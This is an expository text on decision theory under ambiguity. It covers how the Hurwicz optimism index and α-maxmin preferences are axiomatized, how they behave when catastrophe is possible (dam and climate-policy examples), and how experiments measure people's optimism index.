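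### What choices alone can settle

*Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023) gives axioms for α-maxmin that concern only choices between acts. Each index except 1/2 has its own list of axioms. For a fixed index, choices determine a unique set of priors. The theorem therefore takes the index as given, and the axioms don't determine which index to use.

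The complementary pairs in the title are acts that mirror each other, such as gaining 1 if E happens and losing 1 if E happens. In the running example the chooser values the gain at 0.2 and the loss at −0.4. Solving the two equations for the bottom of the range gives

l = (0.2(1 − α) − 0.4α) / (1 − 2α)

which is 0.2 at α = 0 and 0.1 at α = 0.25. At α = 1/2 the gain and the loss would have the same size, both equal to the midpoint of the range, so they would contain no information about its width.

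One of Hartmann's axioms strengthens the requirement that better outcomes make an act better. For this pair, it requires 0.2(1 − α) to be at least 0.4α, so α can again be at most 1/3. The other axiom weakens uncertainty aversion by allowing a chooser to dislike a mixture of two acts, provided they like the mixture of the acts' mirror images enough to compensate.

In an earlier working paper, *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021), Hartmann shows that the indices compatible with a person's choices form a closed interval. In a three-state example, every index from 0 to 3/8 fits, and the set of distributions is four times as wide at 3/8 as at 0. He also proves that the largest compatible set always contains a distribution that gives some possible event a probability of zero. So if every distribution in a proposed set gives every possible event a positive probability, a wider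 set with a more moderate index would fit the choices equally well.

### Finding the set first

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci instead derive a set of priors from the chooser's unambiguous preferences. One act is unambiguously preferred to another if it remains at least as good however the chooser hedges by mixing both with a third act. The index for an act is then its value's position between its lowest and highest expected utility over that set, measured as a fraction of the distance from the lowest.

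This pins down both the set and the index, but the index may vary from act to act. The Hurwicz rule with three states and α = 0.25 shows how much it can vary. A Hurwicz chooser gives a weight of 0.25 to an act's best state and 0.75 to its worst. The set derived from the unambiguous comparisons contains only these weightings and their averages, so no state has a probability above 0.75.

| Bet | Range over the recovered set | Value to the chooser | Index for this act |
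| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On state 1 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Against state 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The same person now counts as fairly pessimistic about one bet and completely pessimistic about the other, although a single index of 0.25, applied to the full set of distributions, explains both choices. An index that varies like this reflects the act at least as much as the person choosing.

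Trying to fix this by requiring the same index for every act leaves only maximin and maximax over the set, which means an index of 0 or 1, when there are finitely many states. Frick and colleagues attribute this result to a 2011 comment by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant, David Kelsey and Gleb Koshevoy.

An interpretation in Xia (2020), *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, helps explain why. In it, an optimistic self picks one distribution from the set and a pessimistic self picks another. The chooser evaluates the act using an average of the two, with a weight of α, the index, on the optimist's pick. Unless the index is 0 or 1, these averages do not reach the corners of the original set, so the recovered set is always smaller. In the running example, the recovered range is 0.2 to 0.4, and the person with an index of 0.25 becomes a pure pessimist.

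### Adding a second ranking

Frick and colleagues conclude that choices between acts are not enough evidence, so they add a second kind. Their chooser has two rankings. The first covers only the comparisons the chooser finds uncontroversial, where one act's expected utility is at least as high as another's under every distribution in the set. This ranking may leave many acts unranked. The second is complete and shows what the chooser would pick if forced to.

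Suppose the chooser in the running example must compare the bet on E with a certain 0.15. If the range for E is 0.2 to 0.4, the bet is uncontroversially better. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, the comparison is open, although a chooser with α = 0.25 would take the bet if forced. Asking about other certain amounts reveals the ends of the range. The forced choices show that the bet is worth 0.2, and the index is the distance of 0.2 from the bottom of the range, as a fraction of the range's width.

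The security-potential dominance axiom links the rankings. An act's security depends on which certain outcomes it uncontroversially beats, and its potential depends on which certain outcomes uncontroversially beat it. If one act has both more security and more potential than another, the chooser must prefer it when forced to choose. The Arrow-Hurwicz theorem has a similar requirement, that an act with a better worst outcome and a better best outcome should be preferred. Together with the other axioms, security-potential dominance yields a single index for all acts and a unique set of priors.

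The solution depends on the chooser's sense of what is uncontroversial. People may judge this differently for reasons unrelated to probability, such as a reluctance to commit themselves. An error in the reported range then causes an error in the index. If someone's true range is 0.1 to 0.5 but they report 0.15 to 0.5, a value of 0.2 implies an index of 1/7 instead of 1/4.

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, start from an incomplete ranking that settles more comparisons. Their chooser prefers one act to another if its lowest and highest expected utilities are both at least as high. For instance, a fan must choose between betting on and against a basketball team whose chance of winning lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Betting on the team has an expected utility between −1.67 and 5, and betting against it has one between 1 and 6.33. The fan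 should prefer to bet against the team because both the lowest and highest values are higher.

If each bet had been better at one end of its range, this ranking would not order them. Bardier and colleagues prove that if a chooser completes the ranking in a way that satisfies the 2004 axioms, the result is α-maxmin with one index for all acts. The index is unique whenever the original ranking left something undecided. They also study the reverse problem of recovering the incomplete ranking from the completed one. This requires knowing the index, because each compatible index gives a different incomplete ranking.

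Their model also allows separate sets of probabilities for the best and worst cases. A loyal fan might discount reports of a heavy defeat when hoping for the best, but accept them when preparing for the worst. This adds realism but makes the index harder to interpret, because the choice of sets can also reflect optimism.

When evidence arrives, a chooser would normally update every distribution in the set and keep the index the same. But Frick and colleagues give a three-state example in which this leads to different values for the same bet, depending on which of two pairs of index and set the chooser starts with. A bet on the first state is worth 1/3 under both pairs, but once the third state is ruled out, it is worth about 0.44 under one pair and 0.5 under the other. Their two-ranking model avoids this conflict because it identifies one set to update.

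### Letting the problem supply the range

The remaining approach is to restrict which sets of priors are possible. Frick and colleagues summarise two models that do this. In one, by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2015), the chooser has exact probabilities for some events, and the set contains every distribution consistent with them. Binmore's Martian is in this position, as is anyone who knows only that a third of the balls in Ellsberg's urn are red. Since the known probabilities fix the range, one bet is enough to determine the index. If a bet on black is worth 1/6, the index is 0.25, and the model excludes the pure pessimist who rules out fewer than 15 black balls.

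Peter Klibanoff, Sujoy Mukerji, Kyoungwon Seo and Lorenzo Stanca (2022) consider an endless series of similar trials, such as repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each distribution in their set treats the trials as independent, with one fixed chance of heads. This makes it possible to isolate the index. A bet that the long-run share of heads will be above 0.6 is certain to win if the chance of heads is 0.7 and certain to lose if it is 0.5. If the chooser's set includes both distributions, the lowest chance of winning is 0 and the highest is 1, so the bet is worth α.

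Another option is to offer people gambles with an explicit range of probabilities. Frick and colleagues describe a model by Brian Hill in which an act can yield a set of lotteries with known odds. If someone knows only that their chance of a prize is between 0.1 and 0.5, and values this as much as a known 0.2 chance, their index is 0.25. The model then applies the same index to uncertainty about the state of the world. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) adds an index to a much wider family of pessimistic rules, and its axioms make the index suitably unique.

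Gul and Pesendorfer's approach relies heavily on these restrictions. It assumes that the chooser takes seriously every distribution that the known facts allow. Someone who dismisses an urn with no black balls as far-fetched considers a narrower range, and an analyst using the method would mistake their caution about the remaining possibilities for milder caution about a wider set. Experiments that estimate an index from the stated contents of an urn rely on the same assumption.

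The assumption is easier to defend when the rule is used to guide a decision, because the chooser can state the range openly and debate it. The range might come from the spread of expert estimates, as it could for the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, or from the structure of the problem. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, derive it from the structure of a disaster-planning problem. In their example, a planner can fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake, or protect all three equally, leaving each with a 1/3 chance of collapse.

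If the planner protects two of the three buildings, exactly one collapses. Under equal protection the expected number is also one, but nobody knows how correlated the failures would be. The chance that all three collapse could be anything from 0, if the failures exclude one another, to 1/3, if the buildings all stand or fall together. The geology and the budget determine this range, but the planner must still choose the index. If total collapse is the only outcome to avoid, a planner with α = 0.25 acts as if its probability were 0.25, and a pure pessimist acts as if it were 1/3.

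## What does the index do when the worst outcome is a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is an outcome far worse than any other outcome of the decision. When one is possible, whether the index still matters depends mostly on which acts could lead to it.

Suppose a valley town must decide whether to build a dam. Without the dam, the town gets 0 for certain. With it, the town gets 100 if the dam holds and loses L if the dam bursts. Nobody has any idea how likely a burst is.

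### When only one act risks the catastrophe

The two acts differ by L in their worst outcomes and by 100 in their best, so the switching value is L/(L + 100). The town should reject the dam at any index below it.

| Loss if the dam bursts (L) | Switching value α* |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 |

As L grows, α* approaches 1 and the choice of index hardly matters, because nearly every index is below α*. Even a town with an index of 0.99 should reject the dam once the loss exceeds 9,900. The argument requires only that a burst be possible, however far-fetched.

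The economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change had roughly this kind of downside. His *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (online copy 2020) calls the possible damage to the planet "essentially unlimited". But it also describes a race between how quickly damages rise and how quickly their probabilities fall as scenarios become more extreme. The Hurwicz rule doesn't use probabilities, so nothing offsets the rising damages.

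One can resist this conclusion by denying that L can grow without limit. If the town's worst possible loss is 2,000, α* cannot exceed 2,000/2,100, or about 0.95, and a town with an index of 0.97 should build. The limit must be on utility, and counting deaths or dollars does not provide one unless utility eventually stops falling as they increase.

A very large best outcome has the opposite effect. If L stays at 1,000 and the benefit of a working dam rises from 100 to a million, α* falls from 0.91 to about 0.001, so all but the most extreme pessimists should build. If the benefit and the loss both grow without limit, α* can approach any value from 0 to 1, depending on the ratio between them.

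### When every act risks it

Now add a third state, in which an earthquake destroys the town whether or not there is a dam. Suppose that this is exactly as bad as a burst, so that both acts have a worst outcome of −L. The scores are then

- with the dam: 100α − (1 − α)L
- without the dam: −(1 − α)L

The catastrophe cancels whatever the size of L, leaving a difference of 100α in favour of the dam. The town should therefore build at any index above 0, and at α = 0 the two acts tie.

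When L is 1,000, adding the earthquake to the list of states moves α* from 0.91 to 0, although building the dam neither causes nor prevents earthquakes. An unavoidable disaster had the same effect in the discussion of column linearity. The effect is more troubling here because almost any realistic list of states includes some catastrophe that could strike whatever the chooser does. The rule's advice about the dam then depends on whether someone thought to list the earthquake.

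The cancellation is exact only if the two worst outcomes are equally bad. If the earthquake would also break the dam and make the worst outcome worse by 10, α* is 10/110, or about 0.09. When the worst outcomes differ a little and the best outcomes differ a lot, only quite pessimistic choosers therefore pick the act with the better worst outcome. In an example from Pittarelli, the ratio of these two differences is 0.1 to 944, so the act with the better best outcome wins at any index above about 0.0001.

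People often invoke the precautionary principle in decisions like these. Peterson showed that certain precise versions of the principle conflict with other decision criteria, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends his results to deep uncertainty. The Hurwicz rule is an unreliable substitute for the principle. It can weigh heavily against an act that introduces a new catastrophe, but this effect disappears if the alternative could end just as badly.

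### Disagreeing about the index or about the damage

Most choices lie between these two cases. Let W be the cautious act's advantage in worst outcomes and D the risky act's advantage in best outcomes. The cautious act wins if (1 − α)W is greater than αD, which is the same as

W × (1 − α)/α > D

The left-hand side is the largest upside the chooser would give up for safety. Two people who disagree about both α and W can arrive at the same figure. Suppose one resident has an index of 0.5 and thinks a burst would cause a loss of 300, while a neighbour has an index of 0.75 and thinks it would cause a loss of 900. Both would reject a dam with an upside below 300 and accept one with an upside above 300.

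Disagreements are just as hard to interpret. If a third resident wants the dam with an upside of 100, they might share the first resident's estimate of 300 but have an index of 0.8. Or they might share the first resident's index of 0.5 but estimate the damage from a burst at only 50. A better flood survey could settle a dispute about the damage but not one about the index, and the town can't tell from the vote alone which dispute it is having. A choice with agreed stakes would help to tell them apart, provided that people use the same index for small decisions as for catastrophic ones.

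According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Strat proposed interpreting the weight on the worst case as the chooser's subjective probability that the uncertainty will resolve unfavourably. Under that interpretation, people who disagree about the index would also be disagreeing about facts. But a fixed index would commit the chooser to the same probability of an unfavourable outcome in every decision, which is hard to believe for decisions as different as choosing a dam and choosing an umbrella.

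### Making the catastrophe rarer

Suppose the dam already exists and the town is considering whether to reinforce it. The dam bursts in 99 of the hundred possible states without reinforcement and in only one with it. A burst now has a utility of 0, and the cost of the work lowers the utility of the best outcome from 100 to 99.

| Act | 1 state | 98 states | 1 state | Hurwicz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
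| Leave the dam alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100α |
| Reinforce it | 99 | 99 | 0 | 99α |

Under the Hurwicz rule, the town should leave the dam alone at every index above 0. Reinforcing the dam and leaving it alone have the same worst outcome, so their ranking depends only on their best outcomes. The 98 states in which reinforcement prevents the catastrophe don't affect the scores.

If we accept column duplication, a completely ignorant chooser may merge the 98 states into one. This makes the result less shocking, but the town still gives up 99 in one state to gain 1 in another. Minimax regret favours reinforcement even after the merger, since the largest regret is 1 with reinforcement and 99 without. Deleting dominated acts before applying the rule doesn't change the choice, because leaving the dam alone isn't dominated. It avoids the cost of reinforcement in the state where the dam would have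 held anyway.

If reinforcement also prevented a burst in the last state, it would yield 99 for certain and α* would be 0.99. A town with an index of 0.25 would pay nothing to reduce the number of catastrophic states from 99 to one, but up to 75 to eliminate the last one.

Making a catastrophe milder does raise an option's Hurwicz score. If a drainage channel raised the utility of every burst from 0 to 50 and lowered the best outcome to 99, α* would be 50/51. The rule therefore gives a planner a reason to limit the damage in the worst case, but no reason to make that case rarer unless the planner can rule it out altogether.

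α-maxmin corrects this if the town knows something about the probabilities. Suppose engineers agree that the chance of a burst is between 0 and 0.5. Leaving the dam alone then has an expected utility between 50 and 100. If reinforcement lowers the highest credible probability to h and leaves the lowest at 0, its expected utility is between 99(1 − h) and 99. At α = 0.25, leaving the dam alone scores 62.5, and reinforcement scores as follows:

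| Highest credible probability after the work (h) | Lowest expected utility | Score at α = 0.25 | Reinforce if α is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 61.9 | never |
| 0.45 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 0.975 |
| 0.01 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 0.98 |

Each reduction in the highest credible probability of catastrophe now raises the score. Reducing it from one in a hundred to zero adds less than 1, so the score no longer jumps when the catastrophe is ruled out.

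The top row shows how much this depends on what the engineers believe. If even one credible engineer thinks reinforcement might be useless, h stays at 0.5, and the work is worse at both ends of the range. The rule therefore counts a measure as beneficial only if the evidence rules out the possibility that it does nothing.

A related formula from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* handles incomplete evidence by applying the Hurwicz weights only to the part of the problem that the evidence leaves open. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that tests have proved the reinforced dam safe and a 0.6 probability that they have settled nothing. Reinforcement then scores 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 99α. If nothing is known about the old dam, it scores 100α, so the town should reinforce at any index below about 0.975.

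### States that are bad whatever anyone does

The earthquake caused trouble because the rule required counting a state that no choice could improve. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that a maximin chooser can sometimes leave such states out without violating the axioms.

Milnor's axioms for maximin assume that any outcome could occur in any state. Puppe and Schlag drop this assumption, since a firm's best possible profit in a recession might be lower than its worst possible profit in a boom. They give this example:

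| Act | Bad state | Good state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0 | 20 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the bad state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the good state. Maximin selects A2. But someone who ignores the bad state and applies maximin only to good states selects A1, and this procedure also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin.

This is because symmetry, the requirement that the names of the states not matter, is the only one of these axioms that compares outcomes across states. It does this by swapping outcomes between states. A 20 cannot be swapped into a state where the highest possible outcome is 1, so the axiom does not apply between the two groups.

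If the ranges of payoffs overlap at more than a single point, and Puppe and Schlag add the certainty-independence axiom, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The added axiom lets them mix every act with the same certain payoff until all the utilities lie in the shared range, where they can be swapped. If the ranges share only one point, as when the bad state allows only 0 and 1 and the good state only 1 and 20, the axioms still permit the chooser to ignore either state. Puppe and Schlag find the same dependence on overlap for minimax regret, which is surprising because regret compares outcomes only within a state.

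They do not discuss the Hurwicz rule, but their outline of Milnor's proof implies that the same problem affects it. The proof uses convexity only in the last step, which removes the best outcome and leaves maximin. The earlier steps, which the Hurwicz rule also relies on, use symmetry across all the states to show that only the best and worst outcomes matter. When the ranges do not overlap, the axioms for the Hurwicz rule therefore also allow a chooser to apply it to the good states alone. A chooser could also score the good and bad states separately and mix the two scores in any proportion, which would add a second free parameter alongside α. In the example, the ordinary Hurwicz rule selects A1 only at an index above 1/11, whereas the version that ignores the bad state selects it at every index.

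Ignoring hopeless states would help the town a lot. Without the earthquake, α* for building the dam returns to L/(L + 100). In the reinforcement problem, removing the state in which the dam bursts either way leaves a choice between (100, 0) and (99, 99). α* is then 0.99, so most towns should reinforce.

However, the axioms permit this but do not require it. The test also covers every outcome that could occur in a state, including the outcomes of acts nobody has proposed. If evacuating the town would save most people from the earthquake, the earthquake state is not hopeless and the chooser can't drop it. Puppe and Schlag note that insurance across all states also creates overlap. Insurance could do this for a burst dam, but not for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to pay the claims.

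### Expert disagreement and climate policy

Economists have used climate change as a test case for decisions without agreed probabilities, and *Uncertainty and decision in climate change economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) surveys the field. In an early application, *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, Woodward and Bishop (1997) argue that a policymaker whose experts disagree widely may face pure uncertainty. By Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem, the policymaker should then focus on the most extreme views instead of the midpoint.

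Woodward and Bishop evaluated global warming policies on this basis with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They connected the approach to the precautionary principle and to the safe minimum standard, a conservation rule under which society preserves a resource unless the cost is unacceptably high.

An invented example shows what their argument implies. Suppose a policy costs 10 and prevents all damage from warming. Nine of ten experts predict damage of 2 and the other predicts 50. The average is 6.8, which is less than the policy costs. Without the policy, the outcome is between −50 and −2, so α* is 40/48, or 5/6, and the Hurwicz rule favours the policy at any lower index. Both α* and the rule's choice would be the same if ninety experts, rather than nine, predicted 2.

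Adding an expert who predicts no damage lowers α* from 0.83 to 0.80, while adding one who predicts damage of 500 raises it to 0.98. Going without the policy can save at most its cost, so a sceptic can add little to the best-case gap unless they think warming is beneficial. The damage an alarmed expert can predict has no such limit. α* therefore depends heavily on who is on the panel, especially on its most alarmed members.

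Choosing the panel is contentious in practice. *Credible Climate Planning* (2026) describes a dispute over whether greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, in which a report by the US National Academies cited no contrarian research, including that of the people who wrote a rival Department of Energy report. In the invented panel, leaving out the sceptic changes the recommendation only for indices between 0.80 and 0.83.

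A policymaker who thinks the number of experts on each side is evidence should not use the rule in this form. That policymaker has some information about the probabilities, and α-maxmin could take it into account.

In *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, van der Ploeg and Rezai studied disagreement among climate models rather than among experts. They used the climate components of three established models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, added a fourth based on Donald Trump's sceptical view, and derived carbon prices and other policies under maximin, maximax and minimax regret. The maximin policies were substantially cautious and the minimax regret policies moderately so, and both relied on a non-sceptical view of warming.

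To see what happens at indices between maximin and maximax, suppose that cutting a share x of emissions costs 100x². A sceptical model predicts no damage, and an alarming one predicts damage of d(1 − x). The Hurwicz score is

−100x² − (1 − α)d(1 − x)

which is highest when x = (1 − α)d/200, up to a maximum of 1. A pure pessimist who expects damage of 80 and someone with an index of 0.5 who expects 160 would both cut emissions by 40%. For any index below 1, a large enough d makes the best policy a complete cut. The sceptical model always gives the best case here and the alarming model the worst, so the rule gives the same answer as expected utility with a probability of 1 − α on the alarming model.

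This calculation assumes that cutting emissions works. *Decision criteria under uncertainty and the climate problem* considers a planner who is unsure about the impact of emissions and the effectiveness of policy, and who must either try to prevent warming or do nothing. The example is set up so that one would expect the planner to act, but the preferred policy depends heavily on the decision rule, the costs and the framing.

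If a policy might fail, the Hurwicz rule can favour doing nothing at every index. Suppose warming would cost 50 and a policy costing 10 might not prevent it. Acting yields −10 at best and −60 at worst, while doing nothing yields 0 or −50. Doing nothing has both the better best outcome and the better worst outcome, so even maximin, the most pessimistic case of the rule, favours it. Minimax regret favours acting, because the largest regret from acting is 10 and the largest regret from doing nothing is 40. *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2016) found that people can reach opposite recommendations even if they agree on time preference, attitudes to risk and the degree of ambiguity.

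Time preference matters because most climate damage lies far in the future. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) treated both the correct climate model and the discount rate as unknown, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Their analysis supported using a relatively low discount rate of 2% a year.

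Under the Hurwicz rule, the discount rate affects the choice by changing the size of the worst case. Suppose a measure costs 10 now and would prevent a possible loss of 2,000 in 100 years' time. At 2% that loss is worth about 276 today, and α* is 0.96. At 5% it is worth about 15, and α* is 0.34. A planner with an index of 0.5 would pay for the measure at the lower rate and refuse at the higher one. If the planner knew only that the rate was between 2% and 5%, the worst case would be the loss discounted at 2%, and α* would again be 0.96.

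## Can an optimism index be measured?

The simplest way to measure a chooser's index is to ask, as Luce and Raiffa suggested, what certain utility x the chooser considers as good as an act that yields a utility of 0 or 1, with no information about which. Under the Hurwicz rule, x is the chooser's index.

An experimenter can offer people money but not utilities. Suppose someone says that an uncertain payment of $0 or $100 is as good as a certain $37.50. Their optimism index is 0.375 if their utility is proportional to money, but √0.375, or about 0.61, if it is proportional to the square root of money. The same answer could therefore come from a mild pessimist or a mild optimist.

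### Asking in probabilities instead of money

Experimenters get around this by offering the same prize on both sides of the comparison. They look for the matching probability, which is the known chance of winning that a person finds as good as a bet with unknown odds. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, a known chance of 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.4, whatever the prize is. The matching probability is therefore Luce and Raiffa's x, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how the person values money.

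Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, put such questions to 3,258 members of a representative internet panel of US households. Respondents chose between two boxes and could win $15 if a ball drawn from their chosen box was purple. Box K held 50 purple and 50 orange balls, while Box U held 100 balls in an unknown mix. The next question lowered Box K's share of purple balls to 25% if the respondent had chosen Box K, or raised it to 75% if they had chosen Box U. The questions continued until the respondent was indifferent, for at most four rounds. The computer picked one of each respondent's choices at random and played it for real money, and 1,590 people won.

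Four rounds narrow the matching probability to a range about 6 percentage points wide. This is precise enough to describe a population but rather coarse for estimating one person's index.

Respondents might also have preferred Box K only because they suspected the organisers of putting few purple balls in Box U. To check this, Dimmock and colleagues ran a further survey in which 250 people could choose their winning colour and 250 could not. Fewer than 1% of those who could choose switched colours, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

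### Separating attitude from belief

When people have no reason to favour either of two colours, an experimenter can assume that their best guess is 50%. The experimenter cannot assume a particular best guess for tomorrow's temperature or a stock price, so a low matching probability for "above 20 degrees" could mean that the person is pessimistic or that they expect a cold day.

Dimmock and colleagues use the model of Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant, in which a chooser has a best guess p but distrusts it to a degree δ. The matching probability of a bet is then

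m = (1 − δ)p + δα

If we add the matching probabilities of a bet on an event and a bet against it, p cancels out, because the two best guesses, p and 1 − p, add up to 1. But the sum, 1 − δ(1 − 2α), depends on both δ and α, so neither can be calculated from the sum alone.

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to control for beliefs without knowing them. As Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, describes it, the method uses matching probabilities for three events that exclude one another and for each pair of them. Here is an invented example:

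| Event | Matching probability | Pair of events | Matching probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15 degrees | 0.28 | Below 20 | 0.58 |
| 15 to 20 degrees | 0.46 | 15 or above | 0.64 |
| Above 20 degrees | 0.34 | Below 15 or above 20 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.36 | Average | 0.56 |

Whatever the person believes, the three single events have an average probability of 1/3 and the three pairs an average of 2/3. In the model, the averages in the table should therefore differ by (1 − δ)/3. They differ by 0.20, so δ is 0.4. The average for single events should be (1 − δ)/3 + δα, which gives 0.36 = 0.2 + 0.4α, so α is also 0.4. The calculation never uses the person's forecast. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other sets of events whose unknown probabilities cancel out.

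The 2018 paper reports an index of aversion to ambiguity and an index of insensitivity to likelihood, neither of which is α. In the model, the aversion index corresponds to δ(1 − 2α) and the insensitivity index to δ. Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse. If δ rises while δ(1 − 2α) stays the same, α must move towards ½, so the optimism index can change even when measured aversion does not. For example, if δ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the aversion index stays at 0.08, α goes from 0.40 to 0.42.

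The calculation also depends on the model, because other sets of probabilities can fit the same choices with a different index, as the discussion of α-maxmin showed. Schmidt recovers the range of probabilities by letting people hedge between a bet on an event and a bet against it. For someone who uses maximin over a range, the odds at which they hedge match the range exactly. This works because maximin sets the index to 0, and Schmidt notes that α-maxmin does not allow the same separation of the range from the index. In his small experiment, people perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock exchange and another participant's behaviour as about an Ellsberg urn, which gives some reason to think that results from urns apply elsewhere.

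*What I Disbelieve* (2026) separates belief from attitude more directly. Participants graded how strongly they disbelieved statements about the colour of a ball and also placed bets. Their gradings showed very little ambiguity aversion (about 9% in one version of the task and 5% in another), but their bets showed the usual amount. This fits Hurwicz's view that the index is not a probability. It also suggests that the attitude may depend on the setting, since it appeared when people could win something and was mostly absent when they only reported what they thought.

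### How optimistic are people?

For a single representative respondent, Dimmock and colleagues estimate an index of 0.44 (0.56 in their convention), which is close to the middle, and a δ of 0.40. Individual respondents differed a lot. In the two-colour question, 52% preferred known odds, 38% preferred unknown odds and 10% were neutral.

Dembo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv with 154 subjects. In each of 50 rounds, subjects divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Prices changed each round, and subjects received their earnings from one round picked at random. A subject who wants to avoid ambiguity can put equal amounts into the two uncertain accounts, even when one costs more.

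For each value of the index, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink a subject's budgets to make the choices consistent with α-maxmin. The best-fitting index was mostly between 0.35 and 0.55, and the median was just below ½. Pure maximin and pure maximax fitted badly, requiring budgets to shrink by more than a third on average.

These results may make people look more moderate than they are. When several indices fitted a subject equally well, Dembo and colleagues reported the one closest to ½. They also assumed that subjects took every possible division of the 2/3 seriously, and assuming a narrower range would give a more extreme index. The α-maxmin model described only 43% of subjects better than a model with a single probability distribution and no ambiguity aversion. The second model did better for 45%, and the two tied for the rest. If someone does not choose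 by α-maxmin, an index fitted to their choices does not measure their optimism.

The payment method also affects the measurement. Dembo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Baillon, Halevy and Li, which found that paying for one randomly selected choice roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment. Some subjects apparently treated the random selection as a hedge. Hedging is less of a problem in the 50-round experiment because subjects did not know what choices were coming.

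### Unlikely gains and losses

The biggest complication is that the same people can seem pessimistic about one bet and optimistic about another. Dimmock and colleagues also asked about boxes with ten colours. Respondents won if the ball was one particular colour, or in another question if it was any of the other nine. The table gives the range of probabilities and the matching probability that their estimates imply for each question:

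| Best guess | Implied range | Implied matching probability | More common choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6% to 46% | 24% | Unknown odds (60%) |
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 48% | Known odds (52%) |
| 90% | 54% to 94% | 72% | Known odds (58%) |

If respondents had followed the original Hurwicz rule and treated Box U as a case of complete ignorance, all three matching probabilities would have equaled α. Reading an index directly from each answer instead gives 0.24, 0.48 and 0.72, which under complete ignorance cannot all be one person's index.

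α-maxmin can explain the pattern with a constant index of 0.44, because the range is lopsided. When the best guess is 10%, there is much more room for the true probability to be higher than lower, so even a mild pessimist likes the bet. A range that extended equally far on both sides of the best guess would not work, since anyone with an index below ½ would then prefer known odds in all three questions. A model with separate sets of probabilities for the best and worst cases, like the one Bardier and colleagues propose, can also produce the pattern with a constant index. The index has been saved, but only by making the range do more of the work, and nobody observes the range directly.

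The index is even harder to measure for very unlikely events. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, warn against extrapolating to them from the moderate likelihoods that most experiments use. In their experiment, about a third of subjects were close to neutral. The others gave very unlikely events too much weight, especially when they considered an event by itself instead of as part of a larger one.

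Such people can accept trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose a chooser with the estimates above considers two mutually exclusive events, each with a best-guess probability of one in a thousand. This chooser values a bet on either event at about 0.177 of the prize, and values a single bet covering both events at the same amount. A trader could sell them the two separate bets for 0.17 each and buy back the combined bet for 0.18. The chooser would lose 0.16 of the prize whatever happened. They could avoid this by considering all their bets together, but the experiment suggests that many people do not.

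Experience can also change the attitude. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* cites work by Ert and Trautmann in which unlikely ambiguous events became less attractive once people had experienced them. People cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Dimmock and colleagues found that people tended to avoid unknown odds when they stood to win money but to prefer them when they stood to lose it. In their model, someone who prefers unknown odds for an evenly balanced loss must have an index above ½. Dimmock and colleagues therefore used separate indices for gains and losses.

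Having two indices, one for gains and one for losses, would be inconsistent with the Hurwicz rule, which requires that the zero of the utility scale not matter. Suppose someone has an index of 0.44 for gains and, say, 0.56 for losses. They value an uncertain gain of 0 or 100 at 44. If they instead receive 100 and then face an uncertain loss of 0 or 100, they value the loss at −44 and the whole at 56, even though the possible final outcomes are the same. Choices that could end in either a large benefit or a catastrophe are even harder to evaluate, because neither index was measured on acts that mix gains with losses.

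The evidence on losses is weaker because those questions were hypothetical. Giving people money to lose might have changed how they gambled, and taking their own money would have been unethical.

### Larger stakes

Linearity requires the same index whatever the stakes, so it implies that an index measured with a $15 prize also applies when lives are at risk.

But people may not choose this way. Suppose someone values Box U the same as a known 40% chance of winning $15. The same person might value an untested treatment that will cure or kill them, with unknown odds, the same as one with a known 10% chance of curing them and a 90% chance of killing them. Their index is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Fear of death does not explain the difference, because both treatments have the same two possible outcomes, so the utilities cancel out of the comparison. If neither answer is a mistake,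 this person's attitude to ignorance depends on what is at stake, and no single index describes it.

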